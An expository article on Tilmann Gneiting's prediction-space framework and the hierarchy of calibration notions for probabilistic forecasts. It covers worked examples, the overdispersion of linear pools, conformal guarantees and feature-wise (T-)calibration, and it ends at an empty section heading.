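# Tilmann Gneiting's prediction spaces and hierarchy of calibration notions

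## Treating forecasts and outcomes as one joint distribution

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes instead of naming a single value. For example, a weather service might state that tomorrow's maximum temperature follows a normal distribution with mean 20 degrees and standard deviation 2 degrees. Statisticians write such a forecast as a predictive distribution F, where F(y) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most y. The outcome is a single number, so a temperature of 23 degrees cannot by itself show whether the distribution was right. Over many days, however, a user can check whether the outcomes behave like random draws from the stated distributions. If they do, the forecasts are called calibrated, and the user can take the stated distributions at face value.

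Calibration is simple to define for a yes-or-no event such as rain. It should rain on 30% of the days for which the forecaster stated a 30% chance. For a real-valued quantity such as temperature or inflation, calibration can be defined in several ways, and a forecast can satisfy one definition but fail another.

Tilmann Gneiting has done much of the work of distinguishing these versions. He heads the Computational Statistics group at the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies (HITS) and is a professor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics gave him its 2026 Wald Memorial Award, according to HITS's *Tilmann Gneiting* (2026). The award includes two lectures, and he chose hierarchies of calibration as the subject of one.

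The framework grew out of the practical problem of combining forecasts, which Gneiting and Ranjan set out to solve in *Combining predictive distributions* (2013). When several experts or models issue distributions for the same quantity, the usual way to merge them is the linear pool, a weighted average of the distributions. Earlier work had found, in special cases, that averaging calibrated forecasts produces an uncalibrated one. To find out how general this was, Gneiting and Ranjan needed to model several forecasts and the outcome jointly. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler had proposed studying the joint distribution of forecast and observation for point forecasts in 1987. Philip Dawid, Morris DeGroot and Julia Mortera had done something similar in 1995 for several probability forecasts of one binary event, and had called for an extension.

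### The prediction space

The extension is the prediction space. It is a probability space, with probability measure Q, whose elements are tuples

(F₁, …, F_k, Y, U).

Here F₁ to F_k are the predictive distributions of k forecasters, Y is the real-valued outcome, and U is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of everything else. U serves a purely technical purpose, explained below. Each draw from Q represents one forecasting occasion, such as one day.

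Unusually, a prediction space treats forecasts as random, just like outcomes. A forecaster issues a different curve on Tuesday than on Monday because the weather charts differ, so the curve varies from draw to draw. A file of past forecasts and outcomes is a sample from Q, and each version of calibration is a statement about Q. The earlier *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) used infinite sequences of forecasts and defined calibration through limits of averages. The prediction space replaces those limits with expectations and probabilities, which makes the proofs much shorter. It describes a single period, but days in a real record depend on one another. Strähl and Ziegel (2017) extended it to cover this dependence in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*.

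What a forecaster knows enters as an information set. Formally this is a sub-sigma-algebra A of the prediction space: the collection of events that the forecaster can tell to have happened or not when issuing the forecast. The forecast may depend on nothing outside A. A forecast is ideal relative to A if it equals the conditional distribution of the outcome given A, that is, if

F(y) = Q(Y ≤ y | A) for every y.

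An ideal forecaster makes perfect use of the information at hand, however little that may be.

A judge usually cannot see A. The forecast itself is visible, though, and conditioning on it gives the property that Alexander Tsyplakov named auto-calibration:

F(y) = Q(Y ≤ y | F) for every y.

An auto-calibrated forecast can be taken literally at face value, because among all the occasions on which the forecaster issues a particular curve, the outcomes follow exactly that curve. Every ideal forecast is auto-calibrated, whatever its information set A. An ideal forecast satisfies F(y) = Q(Y ≤ y | A), and F depends only on A, so averaging over the occasions with the same F gives F(y) = Q(Y ≤ y | F). Conversely, an auto-calibrated forecast is ideal relative to the information in the forecast alone.

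Auto-calibration is hard to check on data. A weather service, for example, rarely issues the same distribution twice, so there is no group of identical forecasts whose outcomes could be compared with it. Gneiting and Ranjan thought empirical tests of auto-calibration were unlikely to be feasible unless forecasters used only a few distinct distributions or the evaluator looked only at certain features of them. In practice, people check weaker properties, including two classic ones.

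### Two properties that data can test

Marginal calibration means that the average forecast equals the overall distribution of outcomes:

E[F(y)] = Q(Y ≤ y) for every y.

The left side depends only on the forecasts and the right side only on the outcomes, so a forecaster could randomly shuffle a year of forecasts among the days without affecting this property. The property is still useful in climate work, where researchers often want to know whether a model reproduces the right long-run distribution.

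The other property, probabilistic calibration, does depend on which forecast went with which outcome. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the value of the predictive distribution function at the outcome. For the forecast of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, an outcome of 23 degrees is one and a half standard deviations above the centre, so the PIT is 0.93. If the outcomes are draws from the stated curves, they should fall below the stated 10% quantile a tenth of the time, below the median half the time, and so on, so the PIT is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Forecasts are probabilistically calibrated when the PIT has this uniform distribution. This is useful in practice because, for continuous forecasts, intervals between stated quantiles then contain the outcome as often as they should.

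Jumps in F spoil the simple version. Suppose a rainfall forecast puts 60% on no rain at all. On every dry day F(Y) equals 0.6, no smaller value can occur, and even a flawless forecast cannot give a uniform PIT. This is where U comes in. The general definition is

Z = F(Y−) + U · (F(Y) − F(Y−)),

where F(Y−) is the value of F just below the outcome. On a dry day Z is now a random number between 0 and 0.6, which fills the gap. If F has no jumps, the second term vanishes and Z is simply F(Y).

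Forecasters usually inspect a histogram of PIT values. A flat histogram supports calibration. A U shape means that too many outcomes land in the tails of the forecasts, so the distributions are too narrow, or underdispersed. A hump in the middle means that they are too wide, or overdispersed. Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast overdispersed if the variance of its PIT is below 1/12 (about 0.083), the variance of a uniform variable, and underdispersed if it is above. The variance is a cruder check than the histogram, since a PIT can have variance 1/12 without being uniform.

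An ideal forecast has both properties. For marginal calibration the proof takes two lines. If F is ideal relative to A, then

E[F(y)] = E[Q(Y ≤ y | A)]
= Q(Y ≤ y),

where the second step is just the rule that conditional probabilities average out to the unconditional one. For the PIT, fix the information in A. The forecast is now a fixed curve and the outcome is a draw from it, so the PIT is uniform. This holds whatever the information happens to be, and so it holds overall.

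### Four forecasters

A small example shows how much these properties can differ. Gneiting and colleagues devised it, and Gneiting and Ranjan restated it in terms of the prediction space. Let μ be a standard normal random variable representing the current state of the atmosphere. Given μ, the outcome Y is normal with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters issue distributions for Y. One of them also tosses a coin τ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and is independent of μ and Y.

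| Forecaster | Predictive distribution | Marginally calibrated | Probabilistically calibrated | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | N(μ, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | yes | yes | yes |
| Unfocused | equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1) | no | yes | no |
| Sign-reversed | N(−μ, 1) | yes | no | no |

The perfect forecaster knows μ and states the true conditional distribution of Y. The climatological forecaster knows nothing about the day and always states N(0, 2). This forecast is also ideal, relative to the empty information set, because Y has this distribution when μ is unknown. The variance of μ and the variance of Y around μ add up to 2. But the perfect forecaster's central 90% interval is about 3.3 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's is about 4.7. Even the strongest form of calibration considered here does not distinguish the two forecasters.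 Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness, the concentration of the stated distributions, subject to calibration. Scores that reward both calibration and sharpness, covered in a later section, do distinguish them.

The sign-reversed forecaster observes μ but centres its forecast on −μ. Because μ and −μ have the same distribution, the average forecast is still N(0, 2), and marginal calibration holds. The individual forecasts, however, are very poor. The difference between the outcome and the forecast centre has variance 5, while the forecast variance is 1, so the 90% intervals contain the outcome only about 54% of the time. The PIT histogram has a pronounced U shape.

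The unfocused forecaster's PIT is exactly uniform although the forecast is wrong. For any level p, let x be the distance of the stated p-quantile above μ on days when τ is +1. On days when τ is −1, the whole forecast sits one unit lower, so the quantile is at distance x − 1. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the outcome falls below the stated quantile with probability Φ(x) on the first kind of day and Φ(x − 1) on the second. The average of these probabilities is p, because the mixture forecast defines x as the value that makes it so, and the errors on the two kinds of day therefore cancel at every level.

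A check of marginal calibration reveals the error, because the average forecast has variance 2.5 while the outcomes have variance 2. The error also shows in individual forecasts. Suppose the forecast is an equal mixture of normal curves centred at 1 and 2. Either μ was 1 and the coin came up +1, or μ was 2 and the coin came up −1. Since μ is standard normal, a value near 1 is much more likely than a value near 2, so the outcome comes from the curve centred at 1 in about 82% of such cases, not the 50% that the forecast implies.

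This matters because many forecasters rely on the PIT histogram alone. In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts each, Gneiting and colleagues obtained essentially flat histograms for the perfect, climatological and unfocused forecasters. They also included a fourth forecaster, based on an example by Thomas Hamill, who assigns each forecast at random to one of three students, each biased in a different way. This forecaster's histogram was essentially flat too, although the PIT is not exactly uniform. Its distribution function departs from uniformity by at most 0.0032, which is too little for an ordinary histogram to show.

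### What happens when calibrated forecasts are averaged

Gneiting and Ranjan used the prediction space to prove that if two or more distinct forecasts are each probabilistically calibrated, any average of them with positive weights summing to 1 is overdispersed. The PIT of the combined forecast has variance below 1/12, which means the forecast is too wide.

The argument is about variances. The PIT of the averaged forecast is the same weighted average of the individual PITs, Z = w₁Z₁ + … + w_kZ_k, and therefore

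var(Z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ).

Each Zᵢ is uniform with variance 1/12, and no covariance can exceed that. So var(Z) is at most 1/12, with equality only if all the Zᵢ are perfectly correlated. Because the Zᵢ have the same distribution, they would then be identical, and every forecaster would have the same PIT on every occasion.

Strictly, the proof needs the PITs to differ, which is a slightly stronger condition than the theorem's stated one, that the forecasts differ. In one contrived exception, z is standard normal and independent of Y, and two forecasters issue N(Y − z, 1) and N(Y − 2z, 4). Both forecasts have PIT Φ(z), so any average of them does too and is perfectly calibrated. Nobody forecasts like this, so the theorem's practical message still holds.

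The simulation that accompanies the theorem shows why the combined forecast is too wide. The outcome is Y = X₀ + X₁ + X₂ + 1.1·X₃ + ε, where the X's and ε are independent standard normal variables. Each of three forecasters knows X₀, which represents public information, and a different one of X₁, X₂ and X₃. Each states the correct conditional distribution given this information, so all three are ideal. Together they know much more than any one of them, so a good combination should be narrower than the individual forecasts. Averaging their distributions instead adds the forecasters' disagreement to the spread.

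The remedy that Gneiting and Ranjan favoured is the beta-transformed linear pool. It passes the averaged distribution function through the distribution function B of a beta distribution:

G(y) = B(w₁F₁(y) + … + w_kF_k(y)).

The two parameters of B are estimated from past data. When both equal 1, B leaves the linear pool unchanged. When both exceed 1, B typically rises more steeply in the middle than at the ends, which pulls probability towards the centre of the forecast. In the simulation, the estimates were 1.49 and 1.44. The table shows the results on 500 test cases, after fitting on another 500. Stated spread is the square root of the average stated variance. The log score is the average logarithm of the stated density at the outcome, so higher is better.

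| Forecast | PIT variance (target 0.083) | Stated spread | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows X₀ and X₁ | 0.081 | 1.79 | −2.018 |
| Knows X₀ and X₂ | 0.086 | 1.79 | −2.022 |
| Knows X₀ and X₃ | 0.085 | 1.73 | −1.992 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | −1.922 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.57 | −1.886 |

The linear pool is wider than any of its three components, as the theorem predicts, but it scores better than all of them. Pooling information improves the forecast even when the pooled distribution has the wrong width, and correcting the width improves it further.

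The improvement from the beta transformation depends on the data. For two-day-ahead temperature forecasts at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, it raised the test score from −2.010 to −1.960. For daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, the score barely changed, from 3.469 to 3.470. Linear pooling is also useful when the component forecasts are too narrow, as they often are, because the extra width it adds corrects this. Gneiting and Ranjan conceded that the simple average may be the better choice when training data are scarce.

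### Only forecasts and outcomes count

The definitions of auto-calibration, marginal calibration and the PIT deliberately leave out how the forecaster arrived at the forecast. They follow the prequential principle, which goes back to Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). (The name joins "predictive" and "sequential".) In the version that Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, call the weak prequential principle, a criterion for judging a forecaster may depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that occurred, not on the strategy behind them. In their example of a criterion that breaks this rule, a forecaster works from a full probability model of all future days, and the judge compares each outcome with the probability that the model gave for that day before any data came in. This breaks the rule because the issued forecasts do not determine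 those probabilities, and two different models can produce the same forecasts on the same record.

The principle is attractive when the forecaster's strategy can't be examined, as with a meteorologist's experienced guess or a rival firm's proprietary model. But checks that follow it can miss large errors. Suppose a forecaster states a 50% chance of some event for everyone in a population made up of two equal groups, and the event happens to 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Overall it happens to 50%, so the forecast is auto-calibrated and no check based on forecasts and outcomes alone can detect a problem. Yet the forecast is off by 30 percentage points for every person. A doctor relying on this forecast who treats patients with a risk above 60% would treat nobody, although half of them face a risk of 80%.

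In the prediction space, this forecaster is again the climatological one, ideal relative to an empty information set. That assessment seems fair if the forecaster could not tell the groups apart, but far too generous if group membership was on file and the forecaster ignored it. We cannot tell from the record of forecasts and outcomes which was the case.

Gneiting and his co-authors know about this but leave covariates out. In *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, Gneiting and Resin (2022) point out that one could add a covariate to the tuple and condition on it, but they keep the simpler setting because it adheres to Dawid's principle. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) do the same in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, and describe auto-calibration as the strongest notion that adheres to the principle, once one allows for randomisation devices such as U. This choice limits the evidence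 a judge may use, without implying that errors within groups are harmless. Where the groups are on record and people care about them, the principle seems a poor reason not to check for such errors.

The difficulty is then deciding how much to condition on. In medicine, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish moderate calibration, under which 10 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 10% have the event, from strong calibration, under which the stated risk is right for every possible combination of predictor values. The 50% forecast is moderately but not strongly calibrated. But Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopic and advise against aiming for it. Multicalibration falls between the two, requiring approximate calibration within each of a chosen collection of subgroups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) presents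 it as a protection against discrimination and includes a proof that, for any collection of sufficiently large groups, some predictor meets the requirement and is only slightly more complex than the description of the groups.

Gneiting and Resin list fairness, stratification, sensitivity and cross-calibration as areas in which a richer prediction space becomes critical. Cross-calibration stays closest to Dawid's principle, because it brings in other people's forecasts instead of covariates. Under Strähl and Ziegel's definition, a forecaster is cross-calibrated with respect to a rival if the PIT remains uniform whatever the rival predicts. The climatological forecaster fails this test against the perfect one. The forecaster who states 50% for everyone would also fail it against a rival who forecast 80% for some people and 20% for others. Among the people to whom the rival gave 80%, four fifths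 of the first forecaster's PIT values would lie in the upper half of the scale.

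## Choosing which kind of calibration to check

Users of forecasts want auto-calibration but can rarely confirm it from data. Marginal and probabilistic calibration are easy to check, but the sign-reversed forecaster is marginally calibrated and the unfocused forecaster is probabilistically calibrated, though neither is auto-calibrated. Intermediate notions require calibration within groups of cases that share a single number, such as the stated chance that the temperature stays at or below 25 degrees. Gneiting and Resin worked out which notions imply which, and Resin and colleagues revised this hierarchy in 2026.

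### Grouping cases by one number

Threshold calibration groups cases by F(t), the stated probability that the outcome will be at most t:

Q(Y ≤ t | F(t)) = F(t) for every t.

If on each of a hundred days a weather service gives a 70% chance that the temperature will stay at or below 25 degrees, threshold calibration requires that it do so on about seventy of them. The forecasts for those days may differ in every other respect, which is why threshold calibration is weaker than auto-calibration.

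The other two notions group cases by a quantile. Let q_α(F) be the stated α-quantile, meaning the smallest value at which F reaches α, and let Z be the PIT. Conditional exceedance probability (CEP) calibration requires

Q(Z ≤ α | q_α(F)) = α for every α between 0 and 1.

Quantile calibration, in the 2026 version, requires

Q(Y < q_α(F) | q_α(F)) ≤ α ≤ Q(Y ≤ q_α(F) | q_α(F)) for every α between 0 and 1.

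For continuous outcomes the two outer probabilities are normally equal, so both must be α. On days when the forecast's 90% quantile is 28 degrees, the temperature should be at or below 28 degrees 90% of the time. The inequalities allow for outcomes such as counts, where the probability can jump from below α to above it at a single value.

Averaging over the groups weakens each notion. Threshold calibration implies marginal calibration, and CEP calibration implies probabilistic calibration. Quantile calibration implies only unconditional quantile calibration, which applies the same two inequalities to all cases together. Unconditional quantile calibration is the same as probabilistic calibration for continuous forecasts, but weaker otherwise.

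| Notion | Cases grouped together | Requirement within each group |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | same F | outcomes follow F |
| Threshold calibration | same F(t) | a share F(t) of outcomes is at most t |
| CEP calibration | same α-quantile | a share α of PIT values is at most α |
| Quantile calibration | same α-quantile | the stated quantile is a correct α-quantile of the outcomes |
| Marginal calibration | all cases | the average forecast matches the outcome distribution |
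| Probabilistic calibration | all cases | the PIT is uniform |

### When the notions coincide

Threshold, quantile and CEP calibration are equivalent if the forecast distribution functions are continuous and strictly increasing on a common interval, and the forecaster chooses from a countable set of forecasts. The first condition makes each distribution function invertible, so F(t) = α exactly when q_α(F) = t. Grouping forecasts by either equation therefore gives the same groups, and within each group Y is at most t exactly when the PIT is at most α. The second condition ensures that the relevant groups have positive probability, but Gneiting and Resin conjecture that the equivalence holds without this condition.

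Even under these conditions, the three notions together do not imply auto-calibration. In one of Gneiting and Resin's examples, a forecaster picks one of two curves with equal probability. The curves are identical up to 2 and differ above it. The true distributions match the forecasts above 2 but deviate from them in opposite directions below 2. At a threshold below 2, both forecasts fall in the same group, so their errors cancel.

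Strong threshold calibration, which Sahoo and colleagues proposed in 2021 for continuous forecasts, detects this error. It requires the whole PIT to be uniform within each group:

Q(Z ≤ α | F(t)) = α for every α and every t.

A threshold above 2 distinguishes the two forecasts, and neither has a uniform PIT on its own. But a similar example with four overlapping curves shows that strong threshold calibration is still weaker than auto-calibration.

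For a binary outcome, Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2013 that probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent. The reason is easy to see when the forecaster uses finitely many probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the event happens with frequency g when the forecaster states p. Treat the event as the lower of the two outcomes. Cases where it happens then spread the PIT evenly between 0 and p, and the rest spread it evenly between p and 1. The density of the PIT for these forecasts is therefore g/p below p and (1 − g)/(1 − p) above it, a jump of

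(p − g) / (p(1 − p)).

A uniform PIT has no jumps, and no other stated probability produces a jump at p, so g must equal p. With three or more outcomes, different forecasts can produce jumps at the same point, and those jumps can cancel.

### Two examples with three outcomes

Gneiting and Ranjan conjectured that with three or more outcomes, a forecast could be marginally and probabilistically calibrated without being auto-calibrated. Gneiting and Resin proved this with an example. The outcome is low, middle or high, and the forecaster issues one of three equally likely forecasts, each favouring a different outcome. The table lists probabilities in the order low, middle, high.

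| Forecast | Stated | True | PIT ≤ 1/4 | PIT ≤ 1/2 | PIT ≤ 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours low | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Favours middle | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Favours high | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The forecast is not auto-calibrated, because when it gives the middle outcome a 50% chance, that outcome occurs 80% of the time. Marginal calibration holds because the stated and true probabilities of each outcome both average 1/3.

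The last three columns show probabilistic calibration. For the forecast that favours the middle outcome, a low outcome puts the PIT between 0 and 1/4, and a middle outcome puts it between 1/4 and 3/4, so the PIT is at most 1/2 with probability 0.1 + 0.8/2 = 0.5. Averaged over the three forecasts, the probabilities that the PIT is at most 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 are exactly 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The distribution function of the PIT is a straight line between these points, so the PIT is uniform.

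The example also passes the threshold check. Two forecasts give a 3/4 chance of an outcome no higher than middle, and their true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.75. The other groups match too. CEP calibration also holds.

If we replace the three outcomes with the intervals from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, and spread the probabilities evenly within each, marginal and probabilistic calibration still hold but threshold calibration fails. The three forecasts give different probabilities for an outcome of at most 1.5, namely 5/8, 1/2 and 3/8, so each forms its own group and errors can't cancel between forecasts. The forecast that favours low outcomes gives 5/8, but the true probability is 0.5 + 0.05, or 11/20.

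The second example keeps the original three outcomes and the same forecasts but changes the true probabilities to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). Threshold calibration still holds. For example, the two forecasts that give a 3/4 chance of an outcome no higher than middle now have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, which again average 0.75. But the probability that the PIT is at most 1/2 is 0.5, 0.35 and 0.5 under the three forecasts, which averages 0.45. So with discrete outcomes, a threshold-calibrated forecast can fail the PIT check.

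### What changed in 2026

The main change is to the definition of quantile calibration. A distribution function that is flat at level 1/2, for example, has a whole interval of medians, and the 2023 definition grouped cases by that interval. Resin and colleagues group them by its lower end, because they think the older definition has limited practical relevance.

Another of Gneiting and Resin's examples shows the difference. One forecast puts half its probability between 0 and 1 and half between 2 and 3, so any value from 1 to 2 is a median. A second puts half between 0 and 1 and half between 3 and 4, so its medians run from 1 to 3. The true probability of an outcome below 1 is 3/4 for one forecast and 1/4 for the other. The 2023 definition treats the two forecasts separately, so both medians are wrong. The 2026 definition groups them because both lower medians are 1, and half the outcomes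 in the group fall below 1, as a median of 1 requires.

Under the weaker definition, CEP calibration implies quantile calibration, which it did not before. But quantile calibration now implies less. Resin and colleagues give a three-outcome forecast that is quantile calibrated but neither marginally nor probabilistically calibrated.

The problem can arise with only two outcomes. Suppose a forecaster states a 30% chance of rain on half of all days and a 70% chance on the rest. It never rains on the 30% days, and it rains on 70% of the others. For a two-valued outcome, the quantile at level α shows only whether the stated probability reaches α. Quantile calibration therefore requires only that it rains on at least a fraction α of the days with stated probabilities of α or more, and on at most a fraction α of the remaining days. This forecaster passes at every α, although the average stated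 chance is 50% and it rains on only 35% of days.

Threshold calibration also guarantees less about quantiles than the earlier examples suggested. Resin and colleagues use the same three forecasts as above, but the one favouring the low outcome occurs 60% of the time and the others 20% each. The true probabilities are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), respectively. The forecast is threshold calibrated, yet the outcome is at or below its lower median only 46% of the time, not the required 50% or more.

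Resin and colleagues also add double PIT calibration, which Lu Yang had introduced for counts. It avoids randomisation by comparing the actual distribution of F(Y) with the distribution it would have if outcomes were drawn from the forecasts. For continuous forecasts it is equivalent to probabilistic calibration, but for discrete ones neither implies the other. The first three-outcome example passes all the checks above but would fail this one, because F(Y) equals 1/2 in 20% of cases, whereas it would in 25% if outcomes were drawn from the forecasts.

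The main open question for real-valued outcomes is whether CEP calibration always implies threshold calibration. Resin and colleagues conjecture that it does. In 2023, Gneiting and Resin conjectured the same for quantile calibration. That conjecture is false under the new definition, but the counterexamples do not settle it for the old one.

### Unordered classes

Classes such as cat, dog and horse have no natural order, and the PIT depends on how we number them. In the first three-outcome example, swapping the middle and high labels breaks threshold, CEP and probabilistic calibration, even though the forecasts and the true probabilities stay the same.

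Confidence calibration, a popular check in machine learning, uses only the probability stated for the class the forecaster considers most likely. Among cases where that probability is 40%, the class should occur 40% of the time. A forecaster can meet this condition and still always be wrong about which class is most likely. This happens if the forecaster always states probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% for three classes whose true probabilities are 40%, 50% and 10%.

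Resin and colleagues therefore introduce modal calibration, which requires that whenever the forecaster predicts a class as most likely, it is the most likely one. This does not replace confidence calibration, since a forecaster who is always certain of a class that occurs 60% of the time is modally calibrated even though their stated probability is too high. They suggest checking both, along with marginal calibration, but have not yet tried this combination in practice. Confidence calibration needs one plot of observed against stated probabilities, and modal calibration needs only a table of predicted against actual classes. Class-wise calibration, which checks the stated probability of every class separately, needs at least one plot per class.

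### Which checks to run first

For real-valued outcomes too, checking the stronger notions takes more work. Threshold and quantile calibration need a separate plot for each threshold or quantile level. It makes sense to start with a PIT histogram and a marginal check, which compares the average forecast with the outcomes, because these take only two plots. If either shows a clear failure, the forecast cannot be auto-calibrated. A failed PIT check also rules out CEP calibration, and a failed marginal check rules out threshold calibration. Small deviations are weak evidence of miscalibration, because even a calibrated forecast will not match a finite record perfectly.

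Passing both checks proves much less, as the three-outcome example shows. The next step is to check the thresholds or quantiles that matter for the decision. For instance, a flood authority should check the stated probabilities that the water will rise above the dyke, even if the PIT histogram looks good.

### Isotonic calibration as a middle way

Arnold and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic conditional laws*, propose a notion that uses the whole forecast but is easier to check than auto-calibration. It relies on the idea that higher forecasts should go with higher outcomes. One forecast is higher than another if it gives the outcome at least as large a chance of exceeding each threshold. The isotonic conditional law is the best estimate of the outcome's distribution, given the forecast, that respects this order. A forecast is isotonically calibrated if it equals this law.

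The three-outcome forecasts are ordered in this way, from the one favouring low outcomes to the one favouring high outcomes. The probability of a low outcome should never rise along this order. In the first example, the true probabilities of a low outcome are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The last two are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average. This gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which match the forecast probabilities. For an outcome no higher than middle, the true probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, which also match. The forecast is therefore isotonically calibrated, although it is not auto-calibrated.

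In the second example, the true probabilities of an outcome no higher than middle are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. These already fall, so no averaging is needed, and the stated probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 are wrong. Isotonic calibration therefore fails, although threshold and quantile calibration both hold.

Auto-calibration implies isotonic calibration, which implies threshold and quantile calibration. Arnold and Ziegel also state that threshold and quantile calibration together imply probabilistic calibration. The second example shows that this is false for probabilistic calibration defined with the usual randomised PIT, but it is true for the weaker, unconditional quantile version.

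Isotonic calibration can be easier to check than auto-calibration because isotonic regression can pool neighbouring forecasts even if each occurs only once, but the forecasts must be comparable. Two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, so neither is higher than the other. If a forecaster changes the standard deviation every time, no two forecasts are comparable, and isotonic calibration becomes the same as auto-calibration and just as hard to check.

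### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal predictive systems guarantee some form of calibration in advance. They assume that past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. They give a band of distribution functions instead of a single distribution. To construct the band, the forecaster tries every possible value for the unknown outcome, refits the model with each value included, and records the lowest and highest resulting curves. One of these values is the true outcome, so the band must contain the curve fitted to the complete data.

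*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that this curve has whatever calibration the model is guaranteed to have on its own training data. The classical systems of Vladimir Vovk and colleagues guarantee only probabilistic calibration. Allen and colleagues define this in its weaker form, which is equivalent to unconditional quantile calibration. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) adapts such a system to the interpolation of deterministic functions, and calibration there also holds only on average over the inputs.

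Allen and colleagues obtain stronger guarantees with two other models. One sorts similar cases into bins and forecasts the distribution of past outcomes in each bin, which gives auto-calibration. The other uses isotonic regression, which gives isotonic calibration. In a simulation in which the spread of the outcome depended on the input, both methods and a classical system based on least squares passed the PIT check. Only the classical system failed the threshold checks. It overstated the uncertainty at low thresholds and understated it at high ones, but the errors cancelled in the PIT. Forecasts of how long patients stay in 18 Swiss intensive care units showed the same pattern. For temperatures at 35 European weather stations, the classical system also appeared threshold calibrated and performed about as well as the others.

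The guarantee applies to some curve in the band, but the forecaster cannot tell which one until the outcome is known, so the guarantee is useful only if the band is narrow. For a classical system trained on n cases, the width is at most 1/(n + 1). For binning, it is usually 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of cases in the bin. For the isotonic method, Allen and colleagues prove that the expected width is at most 14 divided by the sixth root of n. Since no band can be wider than 1, this bound is uninformative unless n exceeds about 7.5 million. In practice the bands were much narrower than the bound. In the intensive care data, most widths were close to zero, although the width was 1 in 54 of 77,312 test cases.

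## Checking one feature of the forecast at a time

The notions of calibration discussed so far need a whole distribution F, but many forecasts are a single number. For example, an ecologist might predict the size of a butterfly population, or a bank might state the loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. The number usually represents a feature of a distribution, such as its mean or its 99% quantile, and a judge can check whether forecasters get that feature right. A functional T is a rule that assigns the value of such a feature to every distribution, so T(F) is the feature's value under the forecast F.

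A forecast is T-calibrated if, among the cases with the same stated value of T, the outcomes' actual T equals that value. Gneiting and Resin write this as

T(L(Y | T(F))) = T(F),

where L(Y | T(F)) is the distribution of the outcome given the stated value. If T is the mean, then on days with a stated mean of 20 degrees, the temperature should average 20 degrees. The condition uses F only through T(F), so it also works for a forecaster who issues just a number X. We simply replace T(F) with X. Threshold calibration is T-calibration for F(t) at every threshold t, and quantile calibration is T-calibration for the quantile at every level.

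### How a perfect forecast can fail

A forecast can be auto-calibrated, and so right about the whole distribution, yet still fail to be calibrated for a single feature. The perfect forecaster from the first section states N(μ, 1) and is auto-calibrated. Now let T be the variance. The stated variance is 1 every day, so all days fall into one group. The outcomes in this group follow N(0, 2), which has variance 2, so the perfect forecast is not T-calibrated. It also fails for the standard deviation and the interquartile range.

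Grouping days by their stated variance causes the problem, because those days can have different means. The variance of a mixture is the average variance plus the variance of the means, here 1 + 1 = 2. The mean does not have this problem, because a mixture of distributions with mean 20 also has mean 20. Quantiles don't have it either, because if each of several continuous distributions puts 10% of its probability below 15 degrees, so does any mixture of them.

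A judge who cares about spread can instead check the second moment, the mean of Y². The perfect forecaster states a second moment of μ² + 1. On days when this equals 5, μ is either 2 or −2, and in both cases the mean of Y² is 4 + 1 = 5, which matches the forecast.

### Identification functions

Gneiting and Resin prove that auto-calibration implies T-calibration whenever an identification function defines T. An identification function V(x, y) compares a stated value x with an outcome y and never decreases as x rises. Negative values mean underprediction and positive values mean overprediction. T(F) is the value of x at which the expected value of V(x, Y), with Y drawn from F, changes sign. In the table, 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

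| Feature | V(x, y) | Where the expected value changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | x − y | at the mean of F |
| α-quantile | 1{y < x} − α | where the probability below x passes α |
| Probability of an outcome of at most t | x − 1{y ≤ t} | at F(t) |

The proof relies on nested conditional expectations. Suppose F is auto-calibrated, and consider all cases with the same stated value T(F) = t. For any number x,

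E[V(x, Y) | T(F)] = E[ E[V(x, Y) | F] | T(F) ]
= E[ ∫ V(x, y) dF(y) | T(F) ].

The first step averages over the cases with the same F, and then over the forecasts in the group. The second step uses auto-calibration, which means that, given F, the outcome is a draw from F. If T is single-valued, the integral is negative for x below t and positive for x above t, because every forecast in the group has T(F) = t. The average over the group then also changes sign at t, so the value of T for the group's outcomes is t. The variance has no identification function, so this argument does not apply to it.

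### Conditional and unconditional T-calibration

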